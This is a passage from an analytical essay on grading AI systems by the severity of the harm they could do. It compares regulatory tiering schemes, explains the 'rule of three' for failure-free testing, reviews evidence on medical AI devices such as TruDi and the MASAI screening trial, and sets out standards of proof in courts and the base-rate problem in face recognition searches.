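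The American grade is narrower than the Canadian directive because it covers only AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If AI summarises an applicant's file and an officer then decides, the Canadian rules apply. An American agency could say that the AI was not high-impact because the officer's own reading of the file was the principal basis. A summary that leaves out the only fact in the applicant's favour could do the same harm in either country.

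### The rules side by side

| Rule | What sets the grade | Who assigns it | What the highest grade triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Points for impact, data, design and other risks | The department that will use the system | Two expert reports, a human final decision, ministers' approval |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Whether the use is on a list or the product needs a safety check | Lawmakers and the Commission write the list; the developer applies it | Risk management, testing, records, human oversight |
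| EU Rule 11 | The worst effect of a decision based on the software | The maker, with a notified body checking from class IIa | Outside review and, in general, clinical studies |
| International device matrix | How ill the patient is and what the software contributes | The maker or regulator that uses it | Nothing by itself; regulators attach the duties |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Whether a professional can check the advice | The maker at first; the FDA can disagree | Device rules apply |
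| IEC 61508 | The tolerable accident rate and how often danger arises | The engineers responsible for the site | A safeguard that fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases of need |
| M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | The federal agency | Testing, assessment, oversight and appeals |

Only Rule 11 makes irreversible harm enough to put a system in the highest grade. Regulators have also had to soften its literal wording the most. In Canada's directive, a harm's reversibility is one of many questions, and under the AI Act the Commission considers it when deciding which uses to add to the high-risk list.

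### Do lists miss new dangers?

A list of uses can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas that lawmakers chose. An AI agent that manages a small publisher's archive and could permanently destroy it falls outside all eight. To cover agents like that, lawmakers would have to amend the act itself, which took them about three years to agree on.

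Defenders of lists reply that a developer can check a list before writing any software and know whether the heavy duties will apply. A general test, such as whether a system could do severe harm, could lead to years of argument over its meaning. This is a good reply, and it is strongest for small firms that can't afford those disputes.

Canada's directive uses a general test instead of a list, but it also has gaps. Departments do not have to assess software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria without judgement, such as a minimum age of 18. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated people's supposed debts largely through simple arithmetic, by averaging their annual income. The better reading is that Canada's directive would cover similar software, because using an average replaced an officer's judgement about what someone had actually earned, though an official could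 perhaps argue otherwise. The case shows that simple software can do severe harm, which a rule based on the software's complexity would miss.

Combining a general definition with a list of specific uses works better than either method alone. M-25-21 gives agencies both, and they must presume that the listed uses are high-impact. The list settles the obvious cases quickly, and the definition covers new dangers that the list omits.

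### Self-grading

Under most of these rules, the organisation that would bear the extra duties does the first grading. In Canada, a department planning a system that scores just above 25% needs an outside review, for which the Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months. The department can avoid that delay by answering a few doubtful questions favourably. This doesn't require dishonesty, because an honest official who believes in a project will tend to see its risks as manageable.

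The Canadian government says outsiders can check the grade a department gives its AI system. Expert reviewers must compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the grade before continuing their review. Departments also publish their assessments, and officials recommend choosing reviewers from outside the department who had no part in the project.

These checks help most at the higher levels. A Level I system gets no expert review, so nobody outside the department has to ask whether it belongs in Level II. Reviewers also check whether the answers are accurate, but the border software would be in Level II even with accurate answers. The department picks the reviewers and may pay them, though the government lists payment as a possible conflict of interest that departments must manage.

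Publication is a weaker check if few people read the assessments or if departments do not publish them. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 published Canadian assessments by August 2024, more than four years after the directive became binding on new systems. Departments might have automated few decisions, or they might not have assessed all the systems they were using.

Handing the grading to a regulator would remove the conflict of interest, but the regulator would know less about each system and would have to grade thousands of harmless ones. It might be more practical for the regulator to re-grade a random sample, including Level I systems, and publish how often it disagreed with the departments' grades. Self-grading would be good enough if departments graded their systems too low in one case in 50, but not if they did so in one case in five.

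### Arbitrary boundaries

Canada's scoring lets a system make decisions alone at 50% but not at 51%, although no fact about harm changes at that point. The points for each question are also a matter of judgement. According to the World Privacy Forum, officials set them by weighing each question's importance against the others, not by measuring how much harm each factor has caused.

Any graded rule will put some similar cases in different grades. Under the FAA's rule, a second death can make a failure catastrophic and its limit 100 times stricter. This is tolerable because a worse failure never gets a looser limit. Canada's points do not guarantee that order, so a system that could get someone killed can score below one that only handles a lot of sensitive data. This fault is more serious than an arbitrary cut-off, and moving the cut-off would not fix it.

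Regulators can also reduce the jump in requirements between levels. In the version of the directive that applied until June 2025, Level II software could decide with no direct human involvement, while a person had to make every final decision in Level III. Under the November 2024 draft, people would help check the quality of Level I and II systems and could override their decisions. A system at 50% would still decide most cases alone, but an officer who noticed a bad refusal could stop it.

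## How much testing severe harm demands, and what medical AI gets

A severity grade protects people only if developers can show that their systems meet it. Premise 5 assumes that testing before release can show this. That depends on how rare the failure has to be, because developers need more failure-free tests to support a claim of a lower failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and one use does not affect the next. The chance that n uses in a row all go well is

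(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who has run n tests without a failure can ask how high p could be before such a record would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than one time in 20, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of a failure rate below 3/n.

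| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free tests required | What that means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 | Three years' work for a hospital that performs 1,000 operations a year |
| 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 | A year's work for 30 such hospitals |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | About 3,400 years of running |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years of running |

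These are minimum figures. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer aiming to show a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failure. A system that only just meets the limit, failing on average once in 10,000 uses, has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure, while one that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. A developer therefore has to build something much safer than the limit to be fairly sure of passing.

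### Where testing runs out

This method cannot practically show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A thousand copies of the software, running day and night, would take about 340 years to log the 3 billion hours required. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software.

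Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

Judged only by its record, a program that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 10,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is about one in 100,000. Engineers usually have other evidence, since they can inspect the design and look at how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could make up for so large a shortfall in testing.

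Both papers concern programs that people wrote line by line. Learned models are probably harder to certify, because nobody can read their rules in the same way. But most medical uses can accept a much looser limit than one in a billion. For the surgical software, which has a limit of one in 10,000, a test programme of 30,000 supervised operations would be large but feasible. Driverless cars, which developers test by the mile, need far more testing.

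### What else can carry the case

An independent safeguard, like the shut-off switch at an industrial plant, can replace a great deal of testing. Suppose an AI controller makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 uses, and a mechanical valve fails at most once in 1,000 times when it has to act. If the two are independent, they fail together at most once in a million uses. A developer can support the two separate figures with 3,000 failure-free tests each. Testing the whole system for one failure in a million would take 3 million. (The combined claim carries a little less than 95% confidence, because either figure could be wrong.)

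Surgery has no equivalent of a shut-off valve, but a surgeon could touch a known bony point with the instrument and check whether the display shows it in the right place. This would catch an error present from the start, but not one that develops ten minutes later.

Redundancy, a second component that does the same job, works well for parts that wear out. It helps much less with software, because two copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input. Butler and Finelli argued that even separately written programs do not solve the problem, because the developer would have to show that they almost never fail together, which no practical amount of testing can do. A backup is most useful when it works on a different principle, as when a radiologist checks software that reads scans, although both may miss the same faint tumour.

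Developers can also restrict how a system is used. A system that reads only adults' scans from one type of scanner will receive fewer unexpected inputs than one that accepts any scan, and its developer can collect a test set that covers the permitted inputs. This works only if hospitals follow the restriction, though, and they may want to use the system on all their patients.

Staged release spreads the testing over time. Software can first run silently, while staff compare its output with decisions doctors made without seeing it. Such tests count towards the 30,000 and put no patient at risk from the software. A few hospitals can then use it under close watch before the rest do.

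Going slowly at that point matters most when harm takes a long time to show. Suppose a fault injures one patient in 2,000, each injury is discovered half a year later, and the maker withdraws the software as soon as it learns of three. If hospitals use the software in 1,000 operations a week from the start, it injures three patients in the first six weeks and another 13 before anyone learns of the third. If a small group of hospitals uses it in 100 operations a week, the first three injuries take over a year to occur and only about one more patient is injured before anyone learns of the third, for a total of about four injuries instead of 16.

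### Test cases that resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Suppose 1% of sinus patients have had earlier surgery that changed their anatomy, and guidance software fails in one in 50 of them and never in anyone else. Its overall failure rate is one in 5,000, twice the limit. A fair sample of 30,000 patients would include about 300 with altered anatomy and produce about six failures. If the developer left those patients out, all 30,000 tests would succeed and the software would appear to meet the limit.

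Trials of medical AI leave out many people. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 34 registered trials of AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women, and nearly all of the 34 excluded children. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, most often by sex or age, and none by language. Hospitals may still use the devices on the people the trials excluded, sometimes in an emergency.

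Performance can drop even when the patients seem similar. More than half of American hospitals used the sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of patients with the condition. Sánchez reports that, on an independent hospital's data, the tool had a 63% chance of scoring a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, when guessing would give 50%. The evaluators found this substantially worse than the developer had reported.

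A good test result can also go out of date without any change to the software. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, describe two ways this happens: the local population changes, or the hospital replaces or updates its scanners. The software then receives images unlike those in its tests.

Updates change the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammogram-reading system. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screening rounds, both gave it to about 45%. This update seems to have been an improvement, but tests of the older version could not have shown that. Strictly, every change resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. That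 would be excessive for a new colour scheme but sensible for a retrained model.

### What AI devices go through in the United States

The FDA's 510(k) route does not require tests on patients. Windecker and colleagues read the public summaries of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024.

| What the summary states about a clinical study | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
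| The maker did one | 505 | 56% |
| The maker did none | 218 | 24% |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 20% |

Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, using stored data; 41 were prospective trials, which follow patients from the moment of use; and 12 were randomised. The summaries did not give the design of the other 259. The public record includes a randomised study for about one device in 75.

By December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a study whose main result was an outcome patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or return to hospital. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy instead, and 25 planned to enroll 500 people or fewer. By the rule of three, a trial of 500 people with no failures can rule out only failure rates above about one in 170, which is too weak a result for surgical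 software that should blind fewer than one patient in 10,000.

These counts are incomplete. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial numbers from the FDA's summaries, which could easily omit trials that began after a product went on sale. They also note that the FDA holds information it does not publish.

More important for premise 4, neither count separates the devices by how much harm a mistake could do. Many AI devices do modest work, such as measuring an organ on a scan that a radiologist will read anyway, and a large trial of every one would be a waste. Three in 1,357 would be alarming if the other 1,354 could kill someone, and much less so if only 50 could. The evidence on the few devices identified as risky is not encouraging. Windecker and colleagues found six implantable AI devices, all of which came through 510(k), and their makers later recalled two. Current rules also let a company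 seek 510(k) clearance for a new device by citing its resemblance to an earlier one that the maker voluntarily recalled.

### Do untested devices fail more often?

If clinical studies catch faults, devices without them should have more problems after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), the study of 182 recalls that Reuters cited, covers 950 devices, 60 of which (6.3%) had recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls.

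Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices in Windecker's set and found a similar gap in the raw numbers. They then used a statistical model of the time before a recall to estimate the risk of recall for a typical radiology device that combines software with equipment.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year, typical device (95% interval) |
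|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The raw share of devices recalled is three times as high without a study as with one, but the modelled risks differ by little more than one percentage point, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Equipment is one likely reason. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment but only 2.1% of those that were software alone, so equipment explains part of the raw gap if devices without studies include it more often. Ren and colleagues also used a method that pulls weak effects towards zero. With only 43 recalled devices, this guards against false patterns, but it can also shrink a real effect.

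Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type but not equipment, while Ren and colleagues adjusted for equipment but not company type. Company type matters a lot, because publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. The companies' products may also be in more hospitals, where more people can find the faults.

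Clinical studies are probably associated with fewer recalls, but it is unclear how much of the difference the studies themselves cause, because a company that pays for a study may also be more careful in other ways.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. The FDA counts corrections as well as withdrawals, so a recall can mean a software update. And if nobody notices a product's mistakes, it isn't recalled for them, so a device that misses cancers could have no recalls.

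Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 recalls of AI devices by the cause the maker gave. Software design was the most common cause, at 42%, compared with 7% for all devices from the 510(k) route. Good testing ought to find many design faults before release.

But Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices was use the maker had not expected. Devices with reports of such use had roughly three times the recall risk, though the margin of error was wide. Such use may never occur in a trial with trained staff and selected patients, so these problems are a reason for staged release and monitoring more than for a longer trial.

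### The TruDi reports

TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent added machine learning in 2021. In those three years, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to Reuters. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly when the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

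Reports rose from about three to about 25 a year. The increase justifies an investigation, but it does not show that AI caused the injuries, or even that the device became more dangerous. The reports do not record how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi. If use grew ninefold, the number of reports per operation stayed about the same. News of a recall or a lawsuit can also prompt more people to report. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event, and many reports lack detail.

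Reports about other devices have also turned out to be unreliable evidence. Medtronic, which makes heart monitors, reviewed 16 reports that its AI had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and told Reuters that the device had missed only one. Outsiders have little to check the company's account against.

Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the arteries that supply it, and they can injure both without any AI. To attribute an arterial injury to the software, an investigator would have to know where the display showed the instrument, where the instrument actually was, and whether a surgeon without the display would have avoided the artery. Even then, the fault could lie in the instrument tracking rather than the AI. The 2023 recall, for instance, concerned the displayed position of an instrument's tip, while the machine learning identifies anatomy and plans routes.

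One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations, and Reuters could not verify them. If the figure is right, it falls far short of a standard of one error in 10,000, but how much that matters depends on what counted as an error and how many errors a surgeon would notice.

The courts have not settled the cause either. Erin Ralph had a stroke after sinus surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022. Before suing, she asked a court to make Acclarent testify so she could find out whether medical negligence or the product had caused her injuries (eDiscovery Today, 2024). The trial court agreed, but a Texas appeals court held that the order was an abuse of discretion (Walker, 2024, *In re Acclarent, Inc*). She later sued without that testimony. Donna Fernihough, who had a stroke after surgery by the same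 doctor in May 2023, sued in federal court.

On 21 September 2026 another Texas appeals court refused Acclarent's request concerning blacked-out passages in documents for one of these lawsuits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The lawsuit was presumably Ralph's, since hers is the one in a state court. More than four years after the operation, the two sides were still disputing access to evidence, and the ruling did not find Acclarent at fault.

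A randomised trial would not have settled the matter before release. Suppose surgeons without AI injure the artery once in 10,000 operations and the AI doubles that rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 235,000 patients in each group, because an operation without a stroke gives almost no information. Engineers could learn much more by placing the instrument at hundreds of known points on a model skull and measuring the error in its displayed position in millimetres, since every measurement is informative. For rare and catastrophic errors, tests like these and a large record of real operations are more informative than a trial that counts injuries.

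### A trial that fits the stakes

In breast screening, missed cancers are common enough for a trial to count. MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, AI scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read every mammogram in this group, and a second read only those with the highest score.

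The researchers first checked whether the new method was safe. After 80,033 women had taken part, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The researchers could count interval cancers only later, because doctors diagnose these between a clear screening result and the next round. Interval cancers are the closest thing to a direct measure of what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

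| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

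The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it was no more than 20% worse than the old one. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the method passed. But the same interval is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the trial a milestone but notes that the 12% drop might be chance. A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a drop of that size.

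The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers is much stronger, but the value of finding them is less certain. It found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared later and been harder to treat, but others might never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm without benefit. The expert panel thinks finding the extra cancers was mostly beneficial, because they were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, though a harmless cancer can also be small and invasive. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

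Even with these limits, MASAI shows what testing in proportion to severity can look like. Missed cancer can kill, so the researchers counted missed cancers as well as correct readings of stored scans. They compared the software with the screening women would otherwise have had, in the population that would use it. They kept a radiologist on every scan and checked safety partway through. Very few of the devices on the FDA's list have public evidence of this kind.

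The trial took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026. By then many Swedish regions had started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and the comparison of versions described earlier already covers version 2.1. Any trial that waits for slow harms to appear will tend to produce results for software that hospitals are replacing, so somebody has to check that the newer version performs at least as well.

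### Monitoring after release

Manufacturers can monitor their products after release to find faults that tests missed, and American law lets the FDA order some of them to do so. But the agency has said its powers and resources for this are limited. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, would therefore concentrate monitoring on devices that are both unpredictable and dangerous. It calls a device unpredictable if it may give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or after a long interval. Existing safety rules would cover other devices.

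Paragon Health Institute proposes two kinds of check. Devices that adapt to new data would repeat the tests they passed before release, at growing intervals if the results stay steady. For devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on language models, real-world errors and near misses would be collected from hospitals' records. Hospitals that use the same device could choose to pool summary figures in a shared registry, without exchanging patients' records, and the registry would alert the maker and the FDA to bad trends.

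The registry is the best part of the plan. It could record both how many times hospitals used a device and how often it failed, which the TruDi reports don't show. It would also find rare faults much sooner than any single hospital could. If a fault injures one patient in 5,000, a hospital performing 1,000 operations a year would see one injury every five years on average, while 100 such hospitals together would see 20 a year.

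Choosing devices by how unpredictable they are is harder to defend, because a predictable device can be wrong every time. A faulty sensor reading would set off Boeing's MCAS every time. A sepsis tool that gives the same patient the same score each time can still miss most patients with sepsis. Paragon Health Institute leaves such errors to ordinary device rules, but hospitals bought the sepsis tool under those rules.

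Repeating the original tests would also only reveal changes in the software. Unchanged software will keep passing them even if the hospital has bought new scanners or its patients have grown older. Paragon Health Institute would allow tests on fresh hospital data, and these should probably be the main check for devices that can do permanent harm. Fresh cases cost more because somebody has to establish the right answer for each one.

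It would make more sense to choose which devices to monitor by the severity of their possible errors, and how to monitor them by how unpredictable they are. A device that could credibly cause death or permanent injury would go into the registry whether or not its outputs vary, while one whose errors are easy to correct could stay out even if they do. This might bring in more devices than Paragon Health Institute intends, which would raise costs for small hospitals. The FDA would also have to sort devices by severity, which neither count of trials attempted.

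Voluntary membership is the other weak point. Paragon Health Institute expects makers to join because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. But a maker with a bad product has the most to lose from a registry that reveals it, and the earlier evidence on medical AI in the courts suggests that makers don't fear lawsuits much. Hospitals could require membership when they buy a device, but they have little reason to unless others join as well.

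Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive, a clearance that lapses unless the maker produces confirming data within a set time. This would combine staged release with monitoring and make the maker responsible for gathering the evidence. It suits products that hospitals use often. A device used in 50,000 operations a year could reach 30,000 monitored operations in about seven months, while one used in 500 a year would need 60 years. For a rarely used device that can do irreversible harm, regulators would have to rely mainly on measuring its errors directly and on independent checks during use.

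## Standards of proof in justice and the case of face recognition

A court cannot measure how often it convicts the innocent by repeating a trial 30,000 times, the way a developer can test surgical software before release. Courts instead control their mistakes with a standard of proof, which sets how sure a judge or jury must be before acting against someone. American judges have long chosen these standards by comparing how much a mistake would harm each side, much as Premise 4 recommends for AI.

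### How American courts choose a standard

In most American lawsuits over money, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than false, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as deportation, where a person stands to lose more than money.

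The difference decided the case of a 12-year-old New York boy accused of taking $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge accepted that the evidence might not prove the theft beyond a reasonable doubt. But New York required only a preponderance of the evidence for children, so he sent the boy to a training school for an initial 18 months, extendable to six years. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship* (1970) and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for children accused of crimes.

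Justice John Harlan explained the choice in a separate opinion. Nobody can be certain what happened in the past, so some verdicts will be wrong whatever the standard. Under a higher standard, courts convict fewer innocent people but free more guilty ones, so the right level depends on how bad each mistake is. Harlan thought a wrong verdict in a money dispute was about equally bad for either side, but that it was "far worse" to convict an innocent man than to let a guilty one go.

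In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a mother asked a court to commit her son, who had a long history of mental illness, to a state hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was not enough, because he stood to lose far more than the state did. But it required only clear and convincing evidence, not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists can rarely be that certain and releasing a seriously ill person can harm him too. The justices also expected doctors, relatives and friends to notice a wrong commitment and have it corrected. They accepted the lower standard partly because the error would stay reversible for a while.

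Three years later, in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a New York law that let judges permanently end parents' rights over their children on a preponderance of the evidence, the standard used in claims for damages. Five of the nine justices held that this was too low and required at least clear and convincing evidence, because of both the kind of loss and its permanence. "Few forms of state action are both so severe and so irreversible," Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in their opinion. Officials can to some degree reverse a deportation or a commitment to hospital, but New York's decisions to end parents' rights were final.

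The dissenting justices wanted to judge New York's procedures as a whole, since parents also had lawyers and several hearings. The majority refused to let those protections make up for a low standard of proof, and noted that the Court had never treated an appeal as a remedy for a low standard. Under Canada's scoring of automated decisions, by contrast, a department can get a lower risk level by offering appeals and audits. The American approach seems better for irreversible losses.

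Although the parents' loss would be permanent, the justices did not require the highest standard of proof. They let states choose any standard from clear and convincing evidence upwards, so a boy facing 18 months in a training school was guaranteed more protection than parents facing the loss of their children for life. This difference makes sense only because the opposite mistake also does serious harm. A court that wrongly refuses to end the parents' rights leaves a child unable to be adopted.

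Death is the clearest case of an irreversible penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that made a death sentence automatic for first-degree murder. Three justices wrote that death differs more from life in prison than a 100-year term does from a term of a year or two, so courts need greater reliability when deciding that death is the right punishment. Theirs was a plurality opinion, since two more justices agreed with the result for other reasons, and it concerned the choice of punishment, not proof of guilt. But juries had already been taking the penalty into account when deciding guilt. A state commission reported in 1949 that they quite often refused to convict people of crimes that carried an automatic death sentence, even when the evidence supported a conviction.

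### The threshold formula

Harlan cited the legal scholar John Kaplan, who had worked out the reasoning as a formula in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of lecture notes, sets it out. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, D<sub>i</sub> the harm of convicting an innocent person and D<sub>g</sub> the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting does an expected harm of (1 − P) × D<sub>i</sub>, and acquitting does P × D<sub>g</sub>. A jury that wants to do the least harm should convict only if

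P × D<sub>g</sub> > (1 − P) × D<sub>i</sub>

If convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as freeing a guilty one, then D<sub>i</sub> = k × D<sub>g</sub>, and the condition becomes

P > k / (k + 1)

The table applies this to three famous sayings, quoted in Teichman (2018), about how many guilty people it is better to free than to punish one innocent person.

| Value of k | Convict only above | Where the number comes from |
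|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Disputes over money |
| 10 | 91% | William Blackstone, the English jurist |
| 100 | 99% | Benjamin Franklin |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher |

This is the B/S rule in another form. The highest acceptable chance that a convicted person is innocent is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks as the harm of a wrong conviction grows. At k = 10 it is one in 11, much higher than the limit of one in 10,000 for the surgical software. The rule allows more risk in court because acquitting may release someone who goes on to hurt people, while doing without the software costs $600.

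Treating the sayings as values of k is a loose reading of them. Blackstone was counting people, and a 91% threshold doesn't necessarily produce ten wrong acquittals for each wrong conviction. DeKay's *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) points out that the ratio can take almost any value, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent. Suppose the evidence makes 800 defendants 95% likely to be guilty and another 200 50% likely. Juries with a 91% threshold convict the 800, of whom 40 are innocent, and acquit the 200, of whom 100 are guilty, which is 2.5 wrong acquittals per wrong conviction. If instead 200 defendants were 99% likely to be guilty and 800 were 50% likely, the ratio would be 200 to one.

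Courts have mostly refused to put a number on reasonable doubt. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a Nevada trial in which the judge told jurors that reasonable doubt meant about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1983, because a number might lower the prosecutor's burden. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) quotes the judge and scholar Richard Posner as saying that most judges choose a figure between 75% and 95% when researchers or colleagues press them for one. Those figures imply that a wrong conviction is between 3 and 19 times as bad as a wrong acquittal.

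*Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* argues that courts should give jurors a percentage anyway. But k varies between defendants. Freeing a man likely to kill again does more harm than freeing a one-time thief, so the formula would let a jury convict the more dangerous man on weaker evidence. The formula also gives no value for k. As *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) notes, choosing a legal standard is a policy decision that probability theory can't settle. The formula is therefore more useful to the people who write rules than to a jury, and the majority in *Santosky* also insisted on setting a standard in advance for a whole class of cases.

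### Searching 10 million photographs

Suppose police compare a suspect's picture with a database of 10 million photographs, and the software wrongly declares a match once in a million comparisons. Each search then returns about 10 innocent people. If there is an even chance that the culprit is in the database, and the software always recognises him when he is, each search also returns half a culprit on average. The share of matches that are right is

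q / (q + N × f)

where q is the chance that the culprit is in the database, N the number of photographs and f the false-match rate. That gives 0.5 / 10.5, or about one in 20.

| Database | False-match rate | Innocent matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 million | 1 in 200 million | 0.05 | 91% |
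| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 83% |

So software that makes one mistake in a million comparisons can still be wrong about 19 times in 20 when it names somebody. For a match alone to reach the 91% threshold, the software's error rate would have to be 200 times lower. A smaller database helps, provided the culprit is just as likely to be in it, because the software has fewer chances to pick out an innocent person. The live system in Western Australia raised few false alarms for the same reason.

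Many face recognition systems return a ranked list of the closest faces instead of declaring a match. The person at the top is more likely to be the culprit than the person in twentieth place, but someone will rank first even if the culprit isn't in the database, and a bigger database will usually contain a closer look-alike. The software also gives each face a similarity score, which officers can mistake for a probability of guilt. A police report put the match with Robert Dillon, the ACLU's client in Florida, at 93%, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). That score measures how similar the two photographs are according to the software, and doesn't account for how many other people were in the database.

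Picture quality matters too. The lawsuit in Dillon's case says an officer used his phone to photograph a restaurant's security footage on a screen. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The search covered a system that at its peak held tens of millions of Florida mugshots and driving-licence photographs, and it returned a list of possible matches, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

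Other evidence can make up for a weak match. In the example, the odds that a match is right are 1 to 20, and a 91% probability requires odds of 10 to 1. Police therefore need evidence that is 200 times as likely to be found if the man is guilty as if he is innocent. Phone records could provide it. If they would place 80% of culprits at the scene but only one in 1,000 innocent look-alikes, a record placing the man there multiplies the odds by 800 and makes the match about 98% likely to be right.

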